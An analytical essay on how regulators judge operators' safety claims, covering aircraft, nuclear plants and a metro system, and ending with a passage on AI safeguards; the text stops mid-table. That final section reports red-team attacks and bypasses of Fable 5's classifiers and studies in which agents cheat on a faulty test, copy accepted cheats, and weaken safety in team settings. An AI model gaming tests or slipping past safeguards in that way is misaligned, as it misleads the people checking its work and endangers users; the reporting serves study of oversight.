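An FAA risk analysis of 3 December 2018 estimated that without a correction, the MAX's design would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or one every three years over 45 years. The risk over a few months looked much smaller. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate comes to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 MAXs were flying in the 19 weeks after the Lion Air crash, which makes about 110 aircraft-years and a chance of a second crash of about 1 in 90.

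But the analysis assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope with the fault. By the end of November, investigators had reported that two crews had faced it on the Lion Air aircraft and that one had crashed. The FAA's reminder should have improved the odds for later crews, but if 1 in 10 still failed, the estimate would rise to about 150 crashes over the fleet's life, and the chance of a crash in those 19 weeks would rise to about 1 in 9.

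On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had set off MCAS again. The crew had switched off the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail by hand. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage pointed to a link with the Lion Air crash. The order stayed in force until November 2020.

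Fuller reports from Boeing would have helped most before the first crash. Between the two crashes, the FAA already knew that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and it had itself forecast 15 more accidents. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had died, but the FAA mistakenly relied on an optimistic assumption about how pilots would respond, similar to the one Boeing had used to certify the aircraft.

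### Peach Bottom, 1987

The NRC once halted a plant because it could no longer trust the people running it. On 31 March 1987, it ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom to shut down after finding control-room staff asleep. The order didn't depend on a broken pump or valve. Lochbaum (2016), in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*, quotes the agency's reason: "I am unable to determine that there is reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

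This put the burden of proof on the company. The NRC had to show only that it had lost its grounds for confidence, not that an accident was likely. Unit 2 stayed shut until May 1989 and Unit 3 until that December, while the company corrected the plant's safety problems to the NRC's satisfaction.

A sleeping control room crew casts doubt on much more than a single cracked part does. The crew notices faults, judges operability and starts the repair clock, so when its members are asleep, every statement that the plant's equipment is operable becomes less reliable. Evidence of misconduct is also often easier to get. An inspector can see a sleeping operator while the reactor runs, but the NRC could confirm Davis-Besse's leaks only after a shutdown.

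### Staff who are afraid to speak

In the autumn of 2026 the NRC found a milder problem at Palisades, which Holtec is trying to restart after the previous owner closed it in 2022. Employees in the quality assurance and supply chain departments hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation, a condition the agency calls a "chilled work environment". The NRC found no violations and judged that the work environment was still healthy across the plant as a whole. But these two departments help ensure that parts and work meet the plant's requirements, so if their staff keep quiet, the company can sign an inaccurate assessment in good faith.

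Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) reports that Holtec had 30 days to produce a plan. The company held meetings, put up posters and appointed an independent team, which is to interview workers in December, report in January and follow up in February. Plant managers may not choose whom the team interviews or alter its findings. The team is the useful part because workers who fear their managers have little reason to believe what those managers tell them.

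The reactor isn't running yet. At the end of November it was fully fuelled and in cold shutdown, with tests of its control and safety systems still to come, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). A source close to Holtec had told The National that the company hoped to have it back in service by March 2027. If the team's report and the restart both stay on schedule, the NRC can read the report before the reactor starts, when waiting for a better answer would be far less disruptive than a later shutdown.

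The NRC has limited power to act when staff are afraid to raise concerns. In 2014, 29 security officers at Palisades told the agency that they weren't comfortable doing so. A spokeswoman told Michigan Public (2014) that this was not a violation and that the NRC could take no enforcement action. US law forbids a company to punish a nuclear worker for raising a safety concern, but staff can be afraid before anyone has been punished.

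The St. Lucie plant in Florida had a similar problem among the staff who run its reactors. Inspectors interviewed more than 75 employees there in 2024. WLRN's *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns* (2025) reports that most of the operations department was reluctant to take concerns to anyone above a direct supervisor. Staff had seen how senior managers reacted to people who did, and believed those managers cared only about production. Inspectors also found two mechanical problems that management had failed to address for years, one of which led to an emergency shutdown. The company defended its management to state regulators and described its plants as safe and reliable.

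### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC is meanwhile reducing its own checks. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported for CNN that the agency was proposing to cut inspection hours by 40 per cent. The final figure was 38 per cent, and the commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026. The staff's proposal gave these annual hours for each site:

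| Area of inspection | Before | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Companies' handling of problems, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), a memorandum from the agency's acting secretary, records two changes the commissioners then made to the staff's proposal. Engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws among other things, had averaged 280 hours a year. Staff proposed 175 hours every year, but the commissioners chose 175 hours every three years, an average of 58 hours a year. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of how well companies find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish. It will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors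 instead of four, and will no longer cover whether employees feel free to speak up. Resident inspectors will look at that instead, and a regional office can order a closer inspection if the residents see signs of trouble.

The NRC bases its case on 25 years of improvement. King reports that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 per cent, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the early 2000s. The agency also made 972 findings in ten years under its procedure for checking how companies handle problems. Twelve were serious enough for a white rating, and none of those came from the team inspection. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that two resident inspectors will stay at every plant.

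The fall in accident precursors and emergency shutdowns is good evidence that reactors have become safer, because neither figure depends much on how hard inspectors look. It is weaker evidence that they will stay as safe with fewer inspections, since the improvement happened under the old programme. The number of minor findings does depend on inspectors. The NRC itself identified the fewest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and the number rose again afterwards. King's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and taking longer to notice a decline in safety.

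An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, though the employee didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident. The agency's Midwest region did not concur with the proposal. Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for most of it, with warnings. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he called an annual engineering inspection essential and opposed making it less frequent before the NRC had reviewed the effects. The commissioners went on to make it less frequent without waiting for that review. Crowell also recalled a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to watch the existing ones.

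A less noticeable change gives the operator's own judgement more weight. Inspectors used to publish many minor findings about safety equipment that had lost some of its margin. Under the new criteria, a loss of margin that doesn't call operability into question counts as minor and will usually stay out of public reports, though the company must still correct it. The owner of V.C. Summer says only the 2022 leak put the generator out of operation, so the earlier leaks there would probably have stayed out of the reports. A company's decision that equipment is operable already determines whether the time limit for repair starts, and unless an inspector disagrees, it will now often determine whether the public learns of the fault.

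The law firm Morgan Lewis expected the changes to begin with the next inspection cycle, and the NRC plans to finish reviewing their effects in December 2028. The commissioners have told staff that they may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked the agency what decline would be enough. The question is fair because a regulator that inspects less will have less evidence of a decline.

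### What makes reliance reasonable

A regulator should be able to see the operator's measurements as well as its conclusions. In February 2026, lapel monitors worn by Palisades workers showed raised levels of airborne radiation, and staff recorded the results as "cross-contaminated". Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) reports that the NRC found nobody had evaluated the data before dismissing them. The agency rated the violations as being of very low significance, and Holtec said no worker had come near the legal dose limit. But an inspector who had received only the staff's conclusion would have had no data to check it against. The ten-second simulator result was also underlying evidence of this kind, as are the test records behind an AI developer's report on its own safeguards.

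Measurements help only if the regulator employs people who can interpret them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts at the NRC. Crowell told Congress that those who had already left were the most senior and experienced.

The regulator also needs to run some tests of its own, though it doesn't need many to catch a careless company. Suppose a plant wrongly passes 20 pieces of equipment in a year. If inspectors recheck 1 in 10 at random, they have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. If they recheck 38 per cent fewer, the chance is still 72 per cent. For a plant with a single error, however, the chance falls from 10 per cent to about 6. Random checks can expose bad habits, but they will usually miss an isolated error such as one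 pair of closed valves, so they can't replace thorough tests by the company.

The regulator should choose the conditions of those tests, or at least approve them. A two-minute pump run at Cooper could not have revealed a fault that takes half an hour to do damage. The NRC, however, is giving plant owners more control over security drills. It has until now staged mock attacks on plants itself, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that it will phase out these drills by 2028 and then watch drills run by the owners. The FAA found a better compromise in September 2025, when it gave Boeing back some of the authority to certify newly built aircraft that it had withdrawn after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare Boeing's work with its own.

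Penalties have to make hiding a fault more expensive than reporting it. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $2 million in lost output, and the fine for hiding it is $5 million. If the regulator has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, hiding the fault costs $2.5 million on average, so the company does better to report it. If the chance falls to 31 per cent, hiding the fault costs only $1.55 million on average, and the fine would have to rise to about $6.5 million to make reporting cheaper again. Most companies have other reasons to be honest, including the cost of an accident, but a regulator that cuts inspections should at least consider raising its fines.

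Treating companies leniently when they come forward has a similar effect. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that a white finding no longer counts towards extra NRC oversight if the company identified the problem itself. This is sensible as long as the regulator treats a company that conceals a similar problem much more harshly. After the MAX crashes, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and set penalties for those that knowingly fail to do so.

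All of this depends on people inside the company being willing to say what they know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 2020 law made it an offence to interfere with the representatives' work for the FAA. Workers also need a way to reach the regulator without going through their employer. Some at St. Lucie wouldn't use an anonymous online form because they feared it would record their computers' addresses, so they passed their concerns to a union representative.

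In the same year, the number of anonymous complaints about St. Lucie in a federal database rose steeply. A regulator can compare such complaints with the concerns that staff raise inside the plant. If anonymous complaints rise while internal reports fall, workers have probably stopped trusting their managers, and the company's assessments may be missing what those workers know.

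## What happened when regulators ordered a halt on incomplete evidence?

At Davis-Besse, the NRC drafted a shutdown order based on indirect evidence and then dropped it. Other regulators have ordered halts. In September 2017 France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, halted all four reactors at the Tricastin plant because a canal embankment might fail in an earthquake. In October 2021 a safety commission took about 60 per cent of the Washington Metro's cars out of service after one of them derailed. Critics of costly caution cite the NRC's shutdown of five reactors in March 1979 over an error in a computer program.

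### Tricastin, 2017

Most of the Tricastin site lies about six metres below the water level of the canal beside it, and an embankment keeps the water out. The plant has to withstand a "design earthquake", which engineers define by adding a margin to the worst earthquake in the local historical record. According to ASN's *Earthquake resistance of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment*, that earthquake happened in 1873 and had a magnitude of 4.7. The design earthquake has a magnitude of 5.2, so it releases more than five times as much energy.

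On 18 August 2017 the plant's operator, EDF, reported that a 400-metre stretch of the embankment might give way in the design earthquake, although it would hold in a repeat of the 1873 earthquake. A flood would knock out the plant's power supplies and cooling systems together. ASN expected that the fuel in all four reactors would then melt within a few hours, on a site that emergency crews would struggle to reach.

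The uncertainty had been known for ten years. IRSN (2017), the institute that gives ASN technical advice, reports that its staff pointed out in 2007 that part of the ground in this stretch was poorly understood. ASN asked EDF for a study in 2012, after Fukushima, but EDF did not survey the ground until 2015 and 2016.

At a hearing with ASN's commissioners on 26 September, EDF offered to put large bags of fill in place quickly and strengthen the embankment later. ASN decided that the bags would not remove the short-term risk and ordered the halt the next day. EDF obeyed, but Industrial Info's *EDF Forced to Shut Tricastin Nuclear Power Plant in France* reported that the company did not agree that all four reactors had to stop during the work.

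EDF's position had some merit. Earthquakes as strong as the one in 1873 have a nominal return period of 1,000 years, so the chance of a stronger one during ten weeks of repairs was about 1 in 5,000. But nobody knew how much stronger it would have to be to breach the embankment. If any stronger earthquake would have done so, running for ten weeks carried about 19 times the 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage that US companies are allowed when they extend a repair deadline. Even if a breach took a 1-in-10,000-year earthquake, the risk was nearly twice that limit, and the accident would have affected four reactors at once.

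The order, ASN's *Décision n° 2017-DC-0606* (2017), required EDF to stop the reactors as quickly as it safely could. Within five working days, EDF had to propose the safest condition to keep them in. It also had to finish surveying the embankment and work out how to strengthen it. The reactors could restart only with ASN's consent, after EDF had shown that the embankment would survive the design earthquake.

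Stopping reduced the heat coming from the fuel, and so the amount of water that emergency crews would have to supply, though a flood would still have cut off the cooling. It was also easier to compare stopping with continuing than at a plant with failed pumps, because EDF's cooling equipment still worked and EDF could shut down in the normal way. But ASN preferred to keep running a neighbouring plant that converts uranium hexafluoride into a safer compound. It ordered the plant's owner, Areva, to make sure it could contain a gas release after a flood.

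In its further work, EDF divided the embankment into three sections. An earlier review had confirmed that the middle 210 metres would survive the design earthquake. EDF could not show the same for the 220 metres upstream, so it piled compacted fill against the embankment there. An earthquake might start a leak in the last 100 metres. EDF calculated that erosion would take more than a week to develop, and it stored material nearby so that workers could treat leaks within days.

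IRSN checked this independently. Its reading of the ground data led EDF to carry out more surveys. IRSN also ran its own calculations, varying the uncertain values to see whether the answer changed. It concluded that the embankment would now hold in the design earthquake, provided EDF monitored it properly, but found no proven margin for a stronger one.

ASN allowed three reactors to restart on 5 December, 69 days after the order (ASN, 2017). The fourth stayed shut for maintenance. According to World Nuclear News' *EDF ordered to extend work on canal at Tricastin*, ASN later required more reinforcement by the end of 2022 but let the plant run in the meantime.

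At full output, the four reactors would have produced about 6 terawatt-hours in those 69 days, or about 1.6 per cent of EDF's nuclear output for the year. The true loss was probably smaller because EDF had maintenance planned. ICIS's *Forced nuclear shutdown triggers EDF target revision, major increase in winter risk* (2017) reported that winter energy prices rose immediately. But once the reactors were earning nothing, EDF finished the surveys and the repair in ten weeks, which settled a question that had stayed open for a decade while they ran.

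### The Washington Metro, 2021–2022

A metro car's wheels are pressed onto their axles and should never move along them. On some of the Washington Metro's 7000-series cars, the wheels crept outwards. If the two wheels on an axle are too far apart, one can leave the rail at a turnout, where trains change tracks. Mechanics check for this by measuring the distance between the backs of the two wheels.

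On 12 October 2021, a 7000-series car on a train carrying 187 passengers derailed in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. One passenger went to hospital and was soon released. WUSA9 reported that the train had already derailed and returned to the rails twice that day.

Some Metro staff had known since 2017 that wheels were moving on their axles. Greater Greater Washington's *Unapproved process change grounds Metro’s 7000-series railcars (again)* counts 52 axles out of tolerance between then and 2021. The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Derailment of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train Near Rosslyn Station* (2023), found that the department responsible had tried to manage the problem but never analysed the trend, which would have shown it getting worse. According to WTOP's *NTSB criticizes ‘ineffective safety culture’ at Metro leading up to 2021 derailment* (2024), nobody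 outside that office knew about the problem before the derailment, so Metro's senior managers could not have given their regulator an accurate assessment even if it had asked for one.

That regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, ordered Metro on Sunday 17 October to withdraw every 7000-series car by 5 a.m. the next day. Investigators had found similar defects on other cars, but according to WMSC (2021), nobody knew how common the defects were or how often mechanics would have to measure the wheels to catch them in time.

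The better reason for withdrawing the whole fleet was that nobody knew how often the wheels needed inspecting. Mechanics had examined the derailed car's wheels at the end of July and approved it for service, 11 weeks before the accident. Until somebody knew how fast the wheels could move, a good measurement was weak evidence that a car would still be safe a month later. A train could also easily include a faulty axle. Of the 2,992 axles on the fleet's 748 cars, 52 were faulty, which is fewer than 2 in 100. But an eight-car train has 32 axles, and if the faults were spread at random, eight cars picked from the fleet had about a 4 in 10 chance of including an axle that had been out of tolerance at some point.

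The 7000-series made up 60 per cent of Metro's fleet. Axios' *Metro railcar issues go beyond recent derailment* (2021) reported that Metro ran only 40 trains on the first Monday, which disrupted thousands of commuters.

Metro began returning the cars to service on 17 December, under a plan that required weekly wheel measurements. Twelve days later the commission found cars in service that did not meet the plan's criteria. According to Trains, Metro said the wheels had failed one measurement but passed a second, more sensitive one. The commission had not approved that procedure.

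Metro may have been right about those wheels, since a better gauge can correct a false alarm. But remeasuring only the wheels that fail lets more faulty ones through. Suppose each measurement catches 90 per cent of faulty wheelsets and the errors are independent. One measurement misses 10 in every 100. If a pass on the second measurement overrides a failure on the first, another 9 get through, for a total of 19. If the second gauge was better, Metro should have asked to use it on every car.

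The commission ordered the whole fleet out of service again on 29 December. According to WTOP's *Metro safety commission orders 7000 Series cars pulled from service again* (2021), Metro now had to specify how often it would inspect the cars, how it would keep any car that failed a safety-critical inspection out of service, and how it would stop staff from introducing procedures outside the plan.

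FOX 5 DC's *NTSB releases final report on 2021 Metro derailment of 7000-series car* reports that the fleet stayed out of service until June 2022 and then returned in stages. The commission continued its checks, and WMSC's *Alexandria Rail Yard Inspection* (2023) records a visit on 6 June 2022 to see how Metro was storing cars that had failed the measurement. The inspector noted six defects.

The orders remained open for another four years. WMSC's *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026) ended them on 7 August 2026, after Metro had rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars to grip the wheels more tightly. Metro had also trained its mechanics in the measurement and given them a calibrated digital gauge. Some of the cars had been collecting data about their movement on the track that nobody regularly reviewed, and Metro's engineers had begun to do so. The commission requires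 Metro to keep these measures in place.

### Five American reactors, 1979

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, or to stay shut in the case of one already under repair. Engineers had designed their pipes with a program that let earthquake loads in opposite directions cancel out. Loads of +10 and −8 came to 2, whereas an accepted method, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 13. The NRC feared that one earthquake could break a cooling pipe and also disable the emergency cooling. Reanalysis found much less wrong than the NRC had feared. NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* reports that workers at Maine Yankee had to stiffen two pipe supports. At Surry 1 in Virginia and FitzPatrick in New York, engineers reworked 159 piping calculations. Twenty-four led to hardware changes, but only 5 of those because of excessive earthquake loads.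 Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had more serious problems. NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* estimates that about 95 per cent of its calculated loads were acceptable in the design earthquake, but that some of the rest might have exceeded their limits at less than half that shaking.

### Evidence, cost and findings

| | Tricastin | Washington Metro | Five US reactors |
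|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the time | Survey of the embankment itself | A derailment, and similar faults on other cars | A design error, with early results from one plant |
| Length of halt | 69 days | About 8 months, with a brief return in December | 10 weeks to over 5 months |
| Cost | Up to 6 terawatt-hours | 60 per cent of the fleet | About $160 million |
| What the halt revealed | 220 metres that needed strengthening | Poor control of inspections, and axles that needed rebuilding | Few faults caused by the error |
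| Restart test | Embankment survives the design earthquake | Cars meet an approved inspection plan | Critical pipes recalculated and repaired |

Only the Metro had had an actual failure. The evidence at Tricastin was a calculation, though it was based on samples from the embankment itself. In 1979 the NRC had early results from Beaver Valley and inferred that the other reactors had the same problem because their designers had used the same program. The inference was reasonable, but it was a poor guide to Maine Yankee. Evidence from sister plants is more useful when inspectors have found the same physical fault at several of them, as they had with the leaks at Davis-Besse's sister plants.

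The cost of the 1979 halt is disputed. In his critique of the NRC, *without regard to economic and social*, Devanney puts it at no less than $350 million and 180,000 barrels of oil a day during an oil crisis. He argues that the plants should have kept running and strengthened their supports at the next planned shutdown. The NRC's own figures for the individual plants add up to about 75,000 barrels a day. Multiplying its daily cost figures by the length of each halt gives roughly $160 million.

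In hindsight, the critics have a strong case even at the lower cost of $160 million. The orders prevented a total of about one and a half years of reactor operation. The NRC had estimated the annual chance of an earthquake stronger than the design level at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for each site. At the higher rate, the chance of such an earthquake during the lost operating time was about 1 in 700. Even if every such earthquake had caused a meltdown, the halt would have been worth its cost only if a meltdown cost more than about $110 billion in 1979 dollars.

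In March 1979, though, the NRC also had to consider weaker earthquakes, which are more frequent. According to Devanney, the program had understated the loads by a factor of three to six, so pipes might have failed in earthquakes well below the design level. Measures short of a shutdown would not have helped much. The NRC's chairman told Congress that running at reduced power would leave the pipes at the same temperature and pressure, and that nobody could forecast an earthquake in time to act.

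The length of the halt is harder to defend than the decision to order it. Maine Yankee's owner told the NRC on 2 April that it had finished the recalculation and fixed the two supports. The agency ended the order 52 days later, after the company had made several more submissions. At $450,000 a day, those 52 days cost about $23 million. A regulator that halts a plant to get an answer should have enough reviewers ready to assess it.

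### Conditions for restart

Tricastin had the clearest restart test. ASN's order specified the earthquake that the embankment had to withstand, so EDF knew what it had to prove. IRSN did its own calculations before the reactors restarted, so ASN did not have to rely on EDF's word that it had proved it.

The first Metro plan also had criteria, but Metro put cars that did not meet them back into service. A restart test therefore has to specify what happens after a failed result, including who may order another measurement and whether the new result can override the first. The regulator also has to check the cars in service, as the commission did in December.

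A regulator can sometimes let a plant restart before every question is settled. The NRC let Surry 1 restart in August 1979 with hundreds of less critical pipe supports still to check. The owner had 60 days to finish, had to report any seriously weak support within 24 hours, and had to shut down if ground acceleration exceeded 0.01 g, one-seventh of the lower of the plant's two earthquake design levels. The NRC set much the same conditions for FitzPatrick. Like operating limits, these conditions set out in advance what will happen if the remaining doubts prove justified.

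### The accident nobody can observe

No strong earthquake struck Tricastin during the 69 days, but that is weak evidence of whether the decision was right, as are Palo Verde's 57 days without an accident. Even on the pessimistic assumption that any earthquake stronger than the historical one would have breached the embankment, regulators would have to order about 5,000 such halts to expect one to coincide with a flood.

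Engineers' findings during a halt are better evidence, but they can show only that a fault existed, not that it would have caused an accident. For example, the 220 weak metres at Tricastin might have lasted for centuries.

On 17 April 1979, while Maine Yankee was shut, a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometres away, and staff felt it in the control room. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* included a joke that for once the NRC had guessed right. But the shaking was too weak to trigger the plant's recorder, and the owner had already found that only two pipe supports needed work. The reactor would almost certainly have come through safely at full power.

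## How do the safeguards of a deployed AI system degrade, and who can tell?

The safeguards of an AI model are harder to inspect than an embankment, a wheel or a pipe support, which an inspector can measure against a limit. These safeguards consist of training and software that the developer changes often, and some users work hard to get past them.

Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because its safeguards are nearly all that separates it from a product available to fewer users. The US company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it gave a small group of cybersecurity organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

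### The layers around Fable 5

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers then check requests and answers for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

When one of these classifiers detects a risky request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Redirection is a little like holding a reactor at reduced power, because the service continues but can do less harm.

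According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 at first also gave weaker answers about building cutting-edge AI. A change log in the model's system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes with a release, records that Anthropic later switched to redirecting these requests too. That made the safeguard easier to observe, because a user can see a redirection notice but can't easily tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

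Access limits determine which safeguards each user gets, as with Mythos 5. Companies monitor for misuse afterwards, and Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Some developers also use human review. If OpenAI's systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, refer the case to the police (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025).

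Anthropic expects the classifiers to make mistakes, so it sets them to redirect many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more dangerous requests but annoys more ordinary users.

Before the launch, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spend thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal bypass, which would unlock a class of dangerous behaviour, although the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some combined with 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results are good evidence of how well the safeguards worked in June against the methods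 known then.

### New bypasses and new models

When somebody finds a way to bypass a safeguard such as a classifier, the classifier itself doesn't change, but at least one person now knows a way round it. Most bypasses are minor and unlock only requests inside the safety margin, but a few unlock a particular dangerous behaviour.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of the US government's response to one reported bypass. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

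A safeguard can also become inadequate without changing if the model behind it improves. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By the time of Fable 5, the company was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models could do much more real scientific work. The old filter would still have caught the same requests, but the ones it let through would have carried more risk.

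Redirection has a similar weakness, because it protects people only if the second model is less capable. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 in answering redirected biology requests. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's ability in biology, but each replacement changes what an attacker gets even when the classifier works perfectly.

### Long conversations

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was.

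OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, the updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, harder conversations. Seven months later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

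The last two figures can't describe the same test, because a rate of safe responses that rose by half can't have started above 67 per cent. OpenAI designed the 2026 test around difficult cases, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but neither result measures how often the safeguard fails with real users. The 2026 update also dealt with risks that appear only when somebody reads several conversations together. A test of one conversation at a time would miss those risks.

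### A filter that nobody had switched on

Developers mostly test the products they sell, but people also use the models elsewhere. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 disclosure that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

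A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same fault removed the safeguard and the record that would have revealed its absence. The auditors who missed the closed valves at Cooper could have inspected them again, but Anthropic's reviewers had no flagged requests to review.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if the model flagged the conversations that mattered. Anthropic's previous risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and the company wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about.

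### Groups of agents

Developers increasingly sell models as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. Agents often work in teams, and two studies from November 2026 found that models that behave well on their own don't reliably behave well in a team.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty. Code could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

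When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

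Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the record nearly always showed that it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the cheating rate after three rounds from 30 per cent to 12 per cent.

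These results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No agent cheated on the second problem given to the large networks. Cheating therefore does not always spread, but a developer who tested only single agents would not have known which models were prone to it.

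*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

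With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On average, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A regulator could not have predicted either result from the other, or from a test of one agent.

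The study attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the harm they found, because it lay outside their own part of the job. After accounting for testing, finding harm and attempting a fix, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covered only Anthropic's models and deliberately set conflicting goals, so it doesn't show how often teams behave this way in ordinary use.

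### Loosening a filter on purpose

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology redirections by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier because of false alarms. The model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, so that Anthropic could release it for other uses while working on a more precise filter. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define which biology requests are dangerous, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The new version still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

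This is a reasonable account, and a filter that stops people asking about their blood tests needs fixing. But the 85 per cent figure doesn't reveal whether the new filter is better or merely weaker. Suppose that the old filter redirected 100,000 requests, of which 100 were dangerous. Two quite different replacements could produce the same reduction:

| | Old filter | More precise filter | Weaker filter |
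|---|---|---|---|
| All redirected requests | 100,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
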